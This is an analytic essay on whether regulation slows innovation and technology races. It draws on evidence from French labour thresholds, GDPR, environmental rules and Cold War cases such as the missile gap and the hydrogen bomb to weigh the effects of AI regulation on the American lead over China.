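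Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, found that the share of innovative companies dips just below the 50-employee threshold. They added a stronger test because companies of different sizes may differ in other ways. This test examined how companies responded when foreign demand for their products rose for reasons outside their control. A bigger market normally leads companies to innovate more, but those just under 50 employees responded far less, apparently because growth would have pushed them over the threshold.

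Aghion and colleagues put these responses into a model of the whole economy and estimate that the rules act like a 2.6 percent tax on profits and reduce total innovation by 5.7 percent. That lowers annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 percent and makes people worse off by the equivalent of at least 2.2 percent of their consumption. Most of the loss comes from companies that innovate less once they reach a certain size.

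Aghion and colleagues found the harm only among small improvements. When they separated patents by how often later patents cited them, or by how new their text was, they found no loss among the radical ones. Their explanation is that a company about to take on the extra duties wants an innovation big enough to grow it well past the threshold. This would reassure a country that cares mainly about breakthroughs, but the finding may not hold elsewhere. Aghion and colleagues cite an earlier study of multinational companies by Griffith and Macartney, which found that strict employment protection reduced radical innovation but not incremental innovation. Aghion and colleagues also cite work finding that protection against dismissal increased innovation, perhaps because employees put more effort into new ideas when their employer cannot threaten to fire them and keep the gains.

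In a summary of their study, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen also warn that the 5.7 percent figure covers only the costs of regulation, and that a society that values job security highly enough might still be better off with the rules.

### What Europe's privacy law did to apps and start-ups

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, took effect in May 2018. It gives people rights over the data companies hold about them and allows fines of up to 20 million euros or 4 percent of annual revenue, whichever is larger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019.

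In a simple model, a developer launches an app if its expected revenue is higher than the cost of building it. GDPR raised the cost, and it lowered the revenue by restricting targeted advertising, so some launches were no longer profitable. The developer of an app already in the store knows its revenue and has to weigh it against only the cost of compliance. The model therefore predicts that launches can fall as soon as developers expect the law, while unprofitable apps disappear when it takes effect.

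Over a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate of new launches fell by 47.2 percent. Developers can rarely tell in advance which apps will succeed, so discouraging launches also prevents hits. The number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40 percent, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a summary of the study. Janßen and colleagues estimate that the law reduces the value users get from apps by 32 percent in the long run. Apps also became less intrusive, though that trend had begun before the law took effect.

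The study's weakness is that it has no proper comparison group. GDPR covers any company that handles Europeans' data, wherever it is based, so few apps were outside its reach. The effect of any other change in the Play Store that spring would therefore be mixed up with the law's. Developers' own accounts support the study's explanation, though. In a survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and one in eleven had decided not to launch one they had built.

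Research on venture capital, the money that investors put into young companies, offers a better comparison. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared deals in the EU with deals in the United States and the rest of the world, before and after the law. European ventures got fewer deals and less money relative to the others. The gap grew much more after the law took effect in 2018 than after its adoption in 2016, which makes a general European slump a less likely cause. The declines were largest for new companies, companies that worked with data and companies that sold to consumers.

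The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. A press release on PR Newswire about an analysis by Jia and Wagman reports 26.1 percent fewer deals a month and 33.8 percent less money per deal, while AdExchanger puts the fall in investment in the published paper at 36 percent. The method can also exaggerate Europe's loss. If an investor moves a deal from Berlin to Boston, Europe loses one deal and the comparison group gains one, so the gap between them grows by two. That gap is still the right measure of whether Europe is falling behind the United States.

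### Small companies pay more

Much of the cost of complying with a rule, such as hiring a data protection officer or getting a legal opinion, is about the same for a start-up as for a large company, but it takes a much bigger share of the start-up's budget. The classic case is American drug regulation, which since 1962 has required companies to prove that a new drug works before they can sell it. Lacy Glenn Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, found that this regulation badly damaged the research productivity of small drug companies, while large ones lost much less and gained sales as their smaller competitors weakened.

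A rule can reduce innovation in an industry while helping the companies that already lead it. Citizens may well object, since they face higher prices and get fewer new products. But if a country's position depends on its few strongest companies, a rule that mainly burdens their small domestic competitors may do the country little harm in the short run. The harm would come later, if the rule had prevented a start-up that would have become the next leader.

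### Can a rule make companies more inventive?

In 1995 Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that well-designed environmental rules can lead companies to innovate, an idea known as the Porter hypothesis. A factory that has to cut its pollution may find it was wasting expensive materials, and the savings can cover part of the cost of compliance or exceed it. Abiri uses the hypothesis to argue that AI rules need not slow developers down, and cites the carmakers Tesla and BYD as products of environmental standards.

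The hypothesis has a weak version, in which rules cause some innovation, and a strong one, in which the innovation also covers the cost of complying with them. *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, 2017) reviewed the evidence and found good support only for the weak version. Environmental rules lead companies to invent cleaner technology, but the gains do not seem large enough to outweigh what the regulated companies pay. It also found that countries that adopt strict rules early suffer small losses in trade, jobs and productivity, mostly in polluting and energy-intensive industries. Transport costs, the quality of local workers and closeness to customers affect where companies invest much more than environmental rules do.

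This evidence partly supports both sides of the AI debate. Regulating first does put a state at a disadvantage, but the disadvantage has been small. Rules also steer innovation towards whatever they require. Rules on pollution produced cleaner technology, so rules on AI safety would probably produce better ways to test and monitor models. That could help safety research keep up with new models without making the models more capable. A strong Porter effect would require AI companies to be overlooking improvements that would pay for themselves. This is plausible for security against theft and for reliability, which customers want anyway, but less plausible for a waiting period before release.

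### Is regulation why Europe lags?

American opponents of AI rules often point to Europe, which has strict digital laws and few leading technology companies. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, the law professor Anu Bradford (2024) argues that this shortage has other causes, so Europe could repeal its digital rules and still not produce a company like Google. European start-ups have to expand across many countries with different languages and laws. Investors have less money for risky ventures, bankruptcy law punishes failure more harshly, and Europe attracts less foreign talent.

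The timing supports Bradford's argument. According to Haag, yearly American investment in computing, software and databases grew more than tenfold between 1995 and 2021, while in other advanced economies it grew two- to fourfold. Most of that period came before GDPR took effect. Haag also says that companies in other advanced economies use less AI partly because they face a shortage of computing power, too few skilled workers, limited access to equity finance and high energy costs.

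By a rough calculation, GDPR could explain only part of the gap in venture investment between the EU and the United States. Over the past decade, annual venture investment has averaged 0.2 percent of GDP in the EU and 0.7 percent in the United States, according to NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment*. Together, 26.1 percent fewer deals and 33.8 percent less money per deal would mean that GDPR cut European investment roughly in half (0.739 × 0.662 ≈ 0.49). Even if this loss were permanent and had lowered the whole decade's average, an assumption that favors Bradford's opponents, the EU would have reached about 0.4 percent without it, little more than half the American level.

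But half is still a large loss, and the causes Bradford names are partly tied to regulation. A law that drives investors away does more harm in a region already short of capital. The evidence is consistent with Europe having been behind for other reasons and its privacy law then making it harder to catch up.

### The rules and the people who apply them

All these studies treat regulation as a quantity. Governance capacity also includes the quality of the officials who apply the rules, which can be high or low regardless of how many rules a country has.

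Some of the burden of GDPR came from confusion about the law. In the German survey, 36 percent of developers said they did not know enough about its details, and one removed several small apps because the legal situation was so unclear. A regulator that answered questions quickly and published clear guidance could have spared them this without weakening anyone's privacy. But capable officials can also make a bad rule more expensive. Aghion and colleagues suggest that the effect of the 50-employee threshold is so visible in France partly because the country has many inspectors and strong unions to enforce it. In other countries, economists often find no bunching of companies below such thresholds.

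In *Bureaucracy and the Future of Global AI Competition*, McBride (2025), an adviser at the Tony Blair Institute, makes the broadest case that the quality of government matters. McBride thinks that people debating AI and power focus on chips, energy, talent and money and neglect the civil service. A state needs competent officials to double its electricity supply, to manage an economy that AI disrupts and to use AI in its own work. States that do this well can export their systems and standards. McBride thinks the United States leads at the frontier but lacks a clear vision of how AI should change its bureaucracy, while China has an effective digital government and experience selling its technology abroad.

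McBride's argument isn't backed by measurements, and some of the available numbers are evidence against it. Estonia, one of McBride's examples of excellent digital government, scores 99.6 for public sector adoption in the Oxford index but only 46 for development and diffusion. It has no frontier AI company, although a country of its size could hardly expect one. China's record in promoting AI is also mixed. Haag cites research showing that local government funds put about $184 billion into nearly 10,000 AI-related companies over a decade, but also press reports from March 2025 that up to 80 percent of the country's newly built computing resources stood idle. Local officials had approved data centres that were badly built or too far from their users. McBride's claim is more convincing about what a leading AI country needs to use its lead than about why it leads.

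### From app makers to frontier labs

AI rules are too recent to have produced much data for studies like these. The EU's requirements for general-purpose models began to apply only in August 2025, and most other AI laws are newer or narrower. For now, any estimate of what AI rules cost has to rely on evidence from other industries, which differ from frontier AI in important ways.

A handful of very large companies build frontier models. The legal and paperwork costs that drove small app developers out of the market are minor for them. They also could not stay below a threshold to escape the rules, as French companies do, because a company that small could not afford to train a frontier model. A law that applies only to these very large companies, as California's does, therefore avoids much of the damage that economists have found. The law would have to set its threshold well above the size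 of promising newcomers, or they would have a reason to stop growing.

Requiring a licence for new AI models would delay frontier companies. The closest parallel is drug regulation, which, unlike GDPR and the French labour rules, makes companies wait for permission before they launch a product. But drug trials take years because doctors have to observe how the drug affects people. Much AI testing runs on computers in days or weeks, so a competent regulator could keep the wait much shorter.

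Estimates of how regulation would affect the American lead over China depend heavily on the parallel chosen. If AI rules slowed American progress by 5.7 percent, as the French rules slowed innovation, and had no effect on China, the lead would shrink by about 0.7 months a year, and a six-month lead would last almost nine years. If they slowed progress by 47 percent, the fall in new apps after GDPR, the same lead would be gone in about thirteen months. The lower figure seems more realistic for rules on safety plans, reporting and audits, since the app figure mostly reflects small developers who could leave the market at little loss. A slow licensing system could do much more harm than either comparison suggests if it delayed the models that companies use for their own research as well as those they sell.

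## What decided earlier technology races?

In the 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that since the 18th century, wide use of new technologies has mattered more to a country's power than early invention. If he is right, a lead of a few months at the frontier matters less than most people in the American debate assume, and a rule that delays a country's AI companies by that long does little harm to its power.

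### Spreading a technology or inventing it

The older view, known as leading-sector theory, is that countries rise by dominating a few new, fast-growing industries, such as cotton textiles in the 18th century or chemicals in the 19th. In this view, the first country to dominate such an industry earns near-monopoly profits and turns them into power.

Ding thinks this view is wrong about where the gains come from. A *general-purpose technology*, such as electricity, keeps improving, has uses in almost every industry and makes other inventions more valuable. Most of its benefit therefore comes from the many ordinary companies that adopt it. *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024) summarizes Ding's argument that broad adoption across many sectors drives long-run growth and decides which nations become prominent.

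Adoption is slow because such a technology arrives in a crude form. Each industry has to adapt it to its own machines and habits, which takes engineers who understand both the technology and the industry, though few of them need to be brilliant. A country that trains many competent engineers and connects them with scientists and businesses adapts faster than one with a small scientific elite. Productivity then rises across its economy, though often only decades after the invention. Ding calls the schools and courses that produce these engineers "skill infrastructure". It included evening lectures for mechanics in the First Industrial Revolution and computer science degrees in the computer age.

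The two theories imply different policies. If power comes from dominating a leading industry, a government should fund elite research and stop its discoveries from leaking abroad. If it comes from diffusion, the government should spend more on ordinary technical education and worry less about leaks.

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews with a reply by Ding, covers the historical cases. Britain rose in the First Industrial Revolution because it had many mechanical and civil engineers, who spread machinery through its factories. But Britain also dominated cotton textiles, so its rise fits both the theory that countries rise by spreading technology widely and the theory that they rise by dominating a leading industry.

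The late 19th century is a better test. Germany had outstanding scientists and the strongest chemical industry, but it was the United States that overtook Britain. Ding argues that this happened because American manufacturers used machine tools to make interchangeable parts, and the method spread from one industry to the next. American companies also applied basic chemical processes more widely than German ones.

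Japan is the most useful case because leading-sector theory predicts the wrong outcome. In the 1980s Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics, and many Americans expected Japan to take over economic leadership. But computers spread faster and more widely through the American economy, including its service companies, and American productivity surged in the 1990s. Ding also uses data from more countries to test whether better software engineering training goes with wider use of computers.

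Ding's theory favours the United States in AI, because he expects it to train and employ AI engineers across more of its economy than China will. The introduction to *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, ChinaTalk's interview with Ding, describes China as much weaker at diffusion than most accounts suggest.

### Objections to Ding's theory

Daniel Drezner, one of the reviewers, finds the history persuasive but doubts that governments can use it. He argues that general-purpose technologies are easy to recognise in hindsight but not in advance, and that few politicians will invest in something that takes thirty years to produce benefits. Ding answers that researchers can already estimate how general a technology is from the range of patents that mention it. He adds that governments can at least use the theory to see what to avoid, such as turning away Chinese students who would become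 AI engineers in the United States.

Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen worry that Ding's reasoning may be circular. If the only evidence that a country had good training institutions is that a technology spread there, the institutions do not explain the spread. Ding concedes that the book does not specify in advance which institutions work, and suggests that decentralised education systems may respond faster to new demands for skills. Not specifying the institutions in advance is a serious weakness because the historical argument rests on three industrial revolutions and a few countries. With so few cases, it is easy to find an institution that the winner had and the loser lacked.

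David Kang's simpler explanation for Japan is that it had too few people. Kang puts its population at about a third of America's, but as Ding points out, it was about half in the 1990s. Ding replies that Japan was a real challenger, since its total output reached 71 percent of America's and its output per person peaked at around 85 percent. But these two figures cannot come from the same measure, because half as many people, each producing 85 percent as much, would produce only about 43 percent as much in total. The 71 percent probably reflects the very strong yen of the mid-1990s.

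The same problem affects the comparison with China. Ding notes that China's output is about 65 percent of America's and concludes that it is further from catching up than Japan was at its peak. But that figure uses market exchange rates. After adjusting for lower Chinese prices, China's economy is already larger than America's, which Japan's never came close to being. Ding is right that China is much less efficient per person, but a state pays for armies and data centres out of its total output. China could therefore become the stronger power while spreading AI less thoroughly than the United States does.

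Drezner's broadest complaint is that the theory leaves out politics. Countries adopt technologies or fail to, and the book covers little of what their governments chose and what they gave up. Four races in which governments made large, visible choices help fill that gap. Historians know these races well, and they are not a random sample.

### The atomic bomb, 1942 to 1945

The Manhattan Project is the standard example of a government *promoting* a technology by mobilising for it. American scientists feared that Germany, where chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, would build an atomic bomb first. The US Army took charge of the work in 1942, built towns for it and tested a bomb in July 1945. At its height, the project cost 0.4 percent of American GDP.

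Germany was hardly competing to build an atomic bomb. In June 1942 its physicists and its armaments chief, Albert Speer, thought a bomb would take three to four years, too long to affect the war, and Hitler decided against a crash programme. Research continued, but according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, it never grew into an industrial effort like the American one.

The Americans did not learn until November 1944 that Germany had no bomb and was far behind in reactor research. The Alsos Mission, a team of scientists and intelligence officers that followed the advancing troops into Europe, found papers in Strasbourg that proved it. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, later noted that this was eight months before the first American test, as quoted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. The Manhattan Project continued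 anyway. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left it after hearing that the Germans had given up, but almost everyone else stayed.

Ruhl and Belfield think the scientists were right to press for a bomb in 1942, given how little they knew (*Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). They also argue that better intelligence could have freed the money spent on the bomb for other weapons and delayed the nuclear age, partly because Soviet spies would have had no project to steal secrets from.

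The theft also matters for *denial*. The American government kept the project secret, and just after the war the Alsos team removed a large stock of radium from a German town the night before Soviet troops arrived. Neither measure kept the bomb from the Soviet Union, which tested one in August 1949, ending the American monopoly after four years.

This time American intelligence had underestimated its rival. The historian Houghton found that officials and scientists had agreed on 1953 as the earliest likely date for a Soviet bomb. The same government had overestimated Germany only a few years earlier, so always discounting warnings about a rival would have helped then but failed with the Soviet Union.

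### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to America. Many Americans concluded that their country was falling behind in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" a theme of the 1960 presidential campaign. The government was again *promoting* a technology, this time based on very poor information.

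| Date | Soviet ICBMs, as estimated by American intelligence |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 possible between mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 likely on launchers by mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers in operation |
| **Actual number in 1961** | **4** |

The estimates come from the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), and the actual number from Day's *Of myths and missiles*. The February 1960 forecast was at least 35 times too high. The United States had about 40 ICBMs, ten times as many as the Soviet Union, and had never been behind. Its first ICBM became operational in September 1959, four months before the first Soviet one, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*.

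American analysts could track Soviet missile tests and knew a good deal about them, but they knew almost nothing about production and deployment. In a draft briefing from February 1961, Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's work on the estimates, wrote that the evidence was so fragmentary that the analysts would rather have given no numbers. They gave numbers anyway because the threat seemed too important to leave out of defence planning. They also decided that a lack of evidence for deployed missiles did not mean there were none. The reasoning was sound, since American spy planes had photographed only part of the country, but it meant that finding no missiles could not lower the estimate.

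Readers also took early estimates of what the Soviet Union *could* build as predictions of what it *would* build. In the February 1960 estimate, which the State Department published as *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, most of the intelligence agencies reported no sign of a Soviet crash programme. The Air Force disagreed and predicted 640 missiles on launchers by mid-1963, against the others' 350 to 450. It stood to gain from a large Soviet threat because it would operate most of the American missiles. Kennedy, who used the Air Force's figures, also stood to gain.

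The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also gained from the exaggeration, and boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. When his son asked why, Khrushchev said that "the important thing was that Americans believed in our power".

The estimates fell sharply in 1961, when the first American spy satellites photographed much of the territory that had been out of reach. The analysts concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build only a few of their cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better design. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) gives the revised figure of 10 to 25 launchers. The Air Force still estimated about 50. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's new defence secretary, recalled in an interview held by the National Security Archive that he had come to office expecting to close the gap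 and found after about three weeks that it was in America's favour.

Better information did not end the build-up. McNamara (1967), in the *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech*, counted 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground launchers and 656 missiles on submarines, and said that security required planning for the worst plausible case. In a passage quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2014), he also blamed an "action-reaction phenomenon", in which each side's weapons prompt the other to build more. An article in War on the Rocks rejects this account and cites three Cold War studies, all prompted by concern that the action-reaction model had badly misled American policy. The Americans first reacted to Soviet missiles that did not exist, then kept building after they knew the truth, so neither a simple action-reaction model nor simple error explains the missile gap. By then the Air Force, its suppliers and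 the strategy of worst-case planning were enough to sustain the programme.

Ruhl and Belfield use the German bomb and the missile gap to warn governments against entering a race by mistake. They accept that some races are real, and they see China and Russia as real threats. But they want governments to gather intelligence vigorously and judge it soberly before racing, because the people who raced by mistake were some of the most capable of their time. They think such mistakes are especially likely with AI, and cite the engineer Missy Cummings, who argues that a country could fake an advance in AI and lead others to spend heavily on chasing it.

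In 2022, Ruhl and Belfield dismissed talk of an "AI gap" with China as frothy. The evidence for a close contest is much better now. Chinese companies release models that anyone can test, so estimates of a six-month American lead no longer rest only on guesswork. Outsiders still know little about companies' unreleased models, military uses of AI, or whether the Chinese government is trying to reach the frontier first. Much like Kent in 1961, American officials have good evidence of what their rival can do but poor evidence of what it has decided to do.

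### Soviet computers

The Soviet state had more control over its computer industry than any democratic government could have. It also had good engineers. A team led by Sergei Lebedev had an electronic computer working in Kyiv by 1951, and in the late 1960s Lebedev's BESM-6 could perform about a million operations a second.

But Soviet institutes and ministries had built many incompatible machines, with little software for any of them. IBM had addressed the same problem with the System/360, a family of large and small computers, announced in 1964, that could all run the same programs. At the end of the 1960s the Soviet government decided to copy the System/360, against Lebedev's advice, so that Soviet users could run the many programs written for IBM machines. The first copies appeared around 1972, about eight years after IBM announced the original and two years after it announced the successor.

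The decision made some sense because it gave Soviet users a common standard and much more software than they could have written themselves. But it also tied the industry to designs that were already old, and engineers spent years copying them when they might have developed their own. Western export controls, a case of *denial*, added to the delay by making it hard to buy components and machines legally.

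The larger failure was in diffusion. Soviet factory managers had to meet production quotas, and a computer could disrupt output for months while workers learned to use it. Planners might also learn from it that the factory had been hiding spare materials. So managers had little reason to want one, and the state could not change that by ordering more machines. In the 1960s the mathematician Viktor Glushkov proposed a national computer network for managing the economy. Ministries fought over who would control it, and in 1970 the leadership declined to build it in full.

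The government also restricted the use of information technology for political reasons. Officials kept even photocopiers under lock, because people could use them to spread banned writing. When the government made computing a compulsory school subject in 1985, most schools had no computers, and many pupils learned to program on paper. By Ding's standard, the country had a very weak skill infrastructure despite its excellent mathematicians.

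Soviet computing therefore shows that a powerful state can have little of the governance capacity that matters here. The Soviet state could command its industry, but it could not get honest information from its factories or change course quickly when a policy failed. It would be a mistake to assume the same of China, whose technology companies compete for customers and have brought smartphones and mobile payments to most of the population.

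### Recombinant DNA

Genetic engineering comes closest to a test of whether restraint causes a country to lose its lead. In the early 1970s, American biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making recombinant DNA. Some of them feared that an altered bacterium might escape and spread cancer or antibiotic resistance.

In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone the experiments its members worried about most, and researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 researchers met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this principle into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines banned some experiments and assigned the rest to four levels of physical containment, from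 ordinary laboratory practice to sealed rooms with filtered air.

The guidelines did slow some people down. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to make bacteria produce human insulin had to take its experiment to a British military laboratory at Porton Down, because the work required the highest level of containment. Genentech, a Californian start-up founded in 1976, succeeded first. It had built the insulin gene chemically instead of copying it from human cells, so it didn't have to follow the strictest precautions. In 1982 its insulin became the first drug made with recombinant DNA to go on sale. The rules may have helped decide which American team won, but the United States still went on to lead the new industry.

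The United States had other advantages that help explain that lead, so it would be wrong to credit the guidelines with it. Its biologists were the best funded in the world, its universities worked closely with business, and investors were willing to back companies with no products. In 1980 the Supreme Court allowed patents on living organisms. The case does show that a country with these strengths could pause briefly, follow strict rules for several years and still lead.

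Officials applied the rules in a way that limited the burden on research. The pause covered only certain experiments and lasted about seven months. The NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1979, as evidence accumulated that the dangers were smaller than the scientists had feared. Britain and other countries adopted similar controls, so American researchers did not have to worry about an unregulated rival.

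The guidelines may also have saved the industry from harsher local rules. In the summer of 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, stopped the riskier experiments. It let them resume in early 1977 under an ordinance that largely followed the NIH guidelines, and Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. This is one of the best historical examples of rules building enough public trust for a technology to go ahead, although nobody can know what the council would have done without the NIH guidelines.

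### How AI differs from these technologies

In all four cases, the quality of a government's information mattered more than how strictly it regulated. American officials kept racing Germany because they did not know its programme had stalled, and they planned against Soviet missiles that did not exist. Soviet planners could not tell what their factories needed. The NIH did better because the scientists who understood the risks helped write the rules and told officials when they could loosen them. No country in these cases lost its lead because of a safety rule, but only the DNA case involved a serious attempt at safety rules, and the dangers there turned out to be small.

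The American government also had influence over these technologies that it lacks over AI. It owned the bomb project and was the only customer for ICBMs, so it could set their pace directly. The NIH paid for most research on recombinant DNA and could enforce its guidelines by threatening to withdraw grants. The guidelines did not bind companies, though most promised to follow them. Frontier AI developers raise their money from investors and customers, so conditions on research grants would hardly affect them. To restrain them, a government needs a law or other leverage, such as its power over exports.

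AI also spreads faster than earlier technologies did. The Soviet Union took four years to match the American bomb and about eight to copy the System/360, while Chinese developers now trail the best American models by about six months. Fast copying makes it harder to keep a technology from rivals and makes invention less valuable, which strengthens Ding's argument that a country should focus on using the technology well. It also leaves less room for a pause like the one in genetic engineering in 1974. That pause lasted seven months, which was a small delay in that field but is longer than the American lead in AI.

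Using AI to build more AI could weaken Ding's argument, because it might make a small lead grow, whereas having an atomic bomb did not help anyone design the next one. AI models could also do some of the work of adapting technology that used to take a generation of engineers. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI is a special case because its ability to replace workers and reproduce itself might become the main reason it spreads. If so, being first would matter more than it did with steam or electricity, and a country short of trained engineers could partly make up for them with compute, where the United States is far ahead. Companies would still have to reorganise their work and decide how far to trust the results, and those changes were a large part of why earlier technologies spread slowly.

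## What happened when a country held back first?

Opponents of AI limits worry that one country will stop while its rival carries on. This is a harder case than the 1974 pause in genetic engineering, when the biologists had no rival government waiting to overtake them. Five episodes, most of them from the Cold War, show that this harder case can end in very different ways. In one of them, the United States considered holding back on the hydrogen bomb but decided against it, so the evidence is an argument about what would have happened if it had held back.

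### The hydrogen bomb, 1949 to 1955

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, some American physicists and politicians wanted to respond with a far more powerful weapon. An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to make light atoms fuse, which can release a thousand times as much energy. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, asked its scientific advisers whether to build a hydrogen bomb as fast as possible.

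In its report of 30 October, the General Advisory Committee (1949) opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. Its chairman was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. The advisers opposed the effort even though they gave a determined programme a better than even chance of success within five years. Six of the eight members present wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted it to invite other countries to join it in a pledge not to build the weapon. Both groups thought that if the Soviet Union built the weapon anyway, America's stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate.

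President Truman overruled them on 31 January 1950. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's former national security adviser, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that the final meeting lasted seven minutes. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, heard that they could, and said that in that case "we have no choice".

| Date | Country | Test | Yield (kilotons of TNT) |
|---|---|---|---|
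| November 1952 | United States | Mike, the first hydrogen bomb, which weighed over 50 tons | 10,000 |
| November 1952 | United States | King, a very large fission bomb | 500 |
| August 1953 | Soviet Union | "Joe-4", a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion | 400 |
| March 1954 | United States | Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that could be adapted for aircraft | 15,000 |
| November 1955 | Soviet Union | First full hydrogen bomb | 1,600 |

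Herbert York, a physicist who had directed one of the two American weapons laboratories, concluded that the United States could have waited to develop the hydrogen bomb. He made the argument in a 1975 article, *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, and in the book *The Advisors*. He imagined that the United States had renounced the bomb in 1950, that the Soviet Union had ignored this, and that the Americans had started a crash programme only after the Soviet Joe-4 test in August 1953.

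The real programme took 33 months from Truman's decision to Mike. At the same pace, a programme that began in August 1953 would have led to a test in the spring of 1956, about half a year after the Soviet one. York thought the test might have come as early as September 1955, because computers had improved and research on fusion would have continued. Either country would then have needed years to produce many hydrogen bombs, and the United States had more factories. It also had King, which was about as powerful as Joe-4, and a big lead in ordinary atomic bombs. *What If Truman Hadn't Ordered the H-bomb Crash Program?* (Wellerstein, 2012) gives the 1955 stockpiles as 3,057 American warheads and 200 Soviet ones.

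York called this the worst plausible outcome. He thought the Soviet bomb would more likely have come in 1957 or 1958, because Mike had shown Soviet scientists that a much better design existed and its fallout may have contained clues to how it worked. Daniel Hirsch and William Mathews developed the idea about fallout in a 1990 article that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) republished. They pointed out that British scientists had learned the key to the design from the debris of the 1955 Soviet test.

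Russian archives have since weakened that part of the argument. Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996) reports evidence from German Goncharov, a Soviet weapons designer turned historian, that his colleagues learned nothing of interest from the Mike test. They kept pursuing an unworkable design until early 1954. But the same archives show that news of each American step, including Truman's decision and the Mike and Bravo tests, made the Soviet effort more urgent. American restraint might therefore still have slowed the Soviet programme by removing pressure rather than by withholding secrets.

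Wellerstein questions York's assumption that American scientists would have found the right design about as quickly after a later start. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found it in 1951 while working on the crash programme, and nobody knows how long they would have needed without that programme.

Bundy accepted York's technical case but thought it failed politically, since no president could have survived a Soviet breakthrough after choosing to stand aside. He thought Truman should have had a third option, an agreement with the Soviet Union to ban hydrogen bomb tests, based on the proposal by Fermi and Rabi. Nobody could be sure that a hydrogen bomb worked without testing it, and the air sampling that had revealed the Soviet test in 1949 would also have revealed a hydrogen bomb test, so the ban could have worked without inspectors. Nobody suggested this to Truman. Vannevar Bush, who had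 run American military research during the war, urged the secretary of state in 1952 to delay Mike and seek such a ban, but by then the programme had too much support.

Stalin would probably have refused to hold back. He strongly suspected that American proposals for international control of atomic energy were a way to keep the American monopoly, according to a 1995 review of Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books. Andrei Sakharov, the physicist who contributed most to the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. The American Institute of Physics' *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution* quotes him describing his own outlook at the time as almost a mirror image of Teller's.

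Yet Soviet leaders were also reacting to an American programme that hardly existed. Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* describes how a report from the spy Klaus Fuchs convinced them in 1948 that the Americans were working intensively on a hydrogen bomb. They responded by setting up the team that included Sakharov. The American work had low priority until late 1949.

### Biological weapons, 1969 to 1992

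By the late 1960s both superpowers had advanced biological weapons (Tucker and Mahan, 2009, *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*). On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up its own, whatever other countries did. He extended the decision to toxins three months later. Over the next three years the government destroyed its entire stockpile and kept only defensive research, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*.

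Nixon's decision helped produce the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Britain had already proposed a ban, and the Soviet Union dropped its opposition in 1971. But Soviet and American negotiators removed the British draft's provisions for on-site inspection. At the end of 1971, a few months before signing, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own biological weapons programme, according to a history published by CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls the result by far the largest such programme any country has undertaken.

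The outside world learned little about the Soviet biological weapons programme for almost twenty years. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments grasped the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted that it existed in 1992.

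This is the clearest case of a rival exploiting restraint, but it is hard to identify any military loss to the United States. It had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack, and germs are poor weapons for most battles because they act slowly and can spread back to the attacker. The Soviet Union never used its arsenal against the West or won a concession with it. A Soviet attack would have put American soldiers and civilians in great danger, especially from strains bred to resist antibiotics, but an American germ arsenal would not have protected them. They needed vaccines, detectors and better intelligence, all of which the treaty allowed. The most serious harm from Nixon's decision was probably that the treaty made it easier to believe the threat of biological weapons had gone away.

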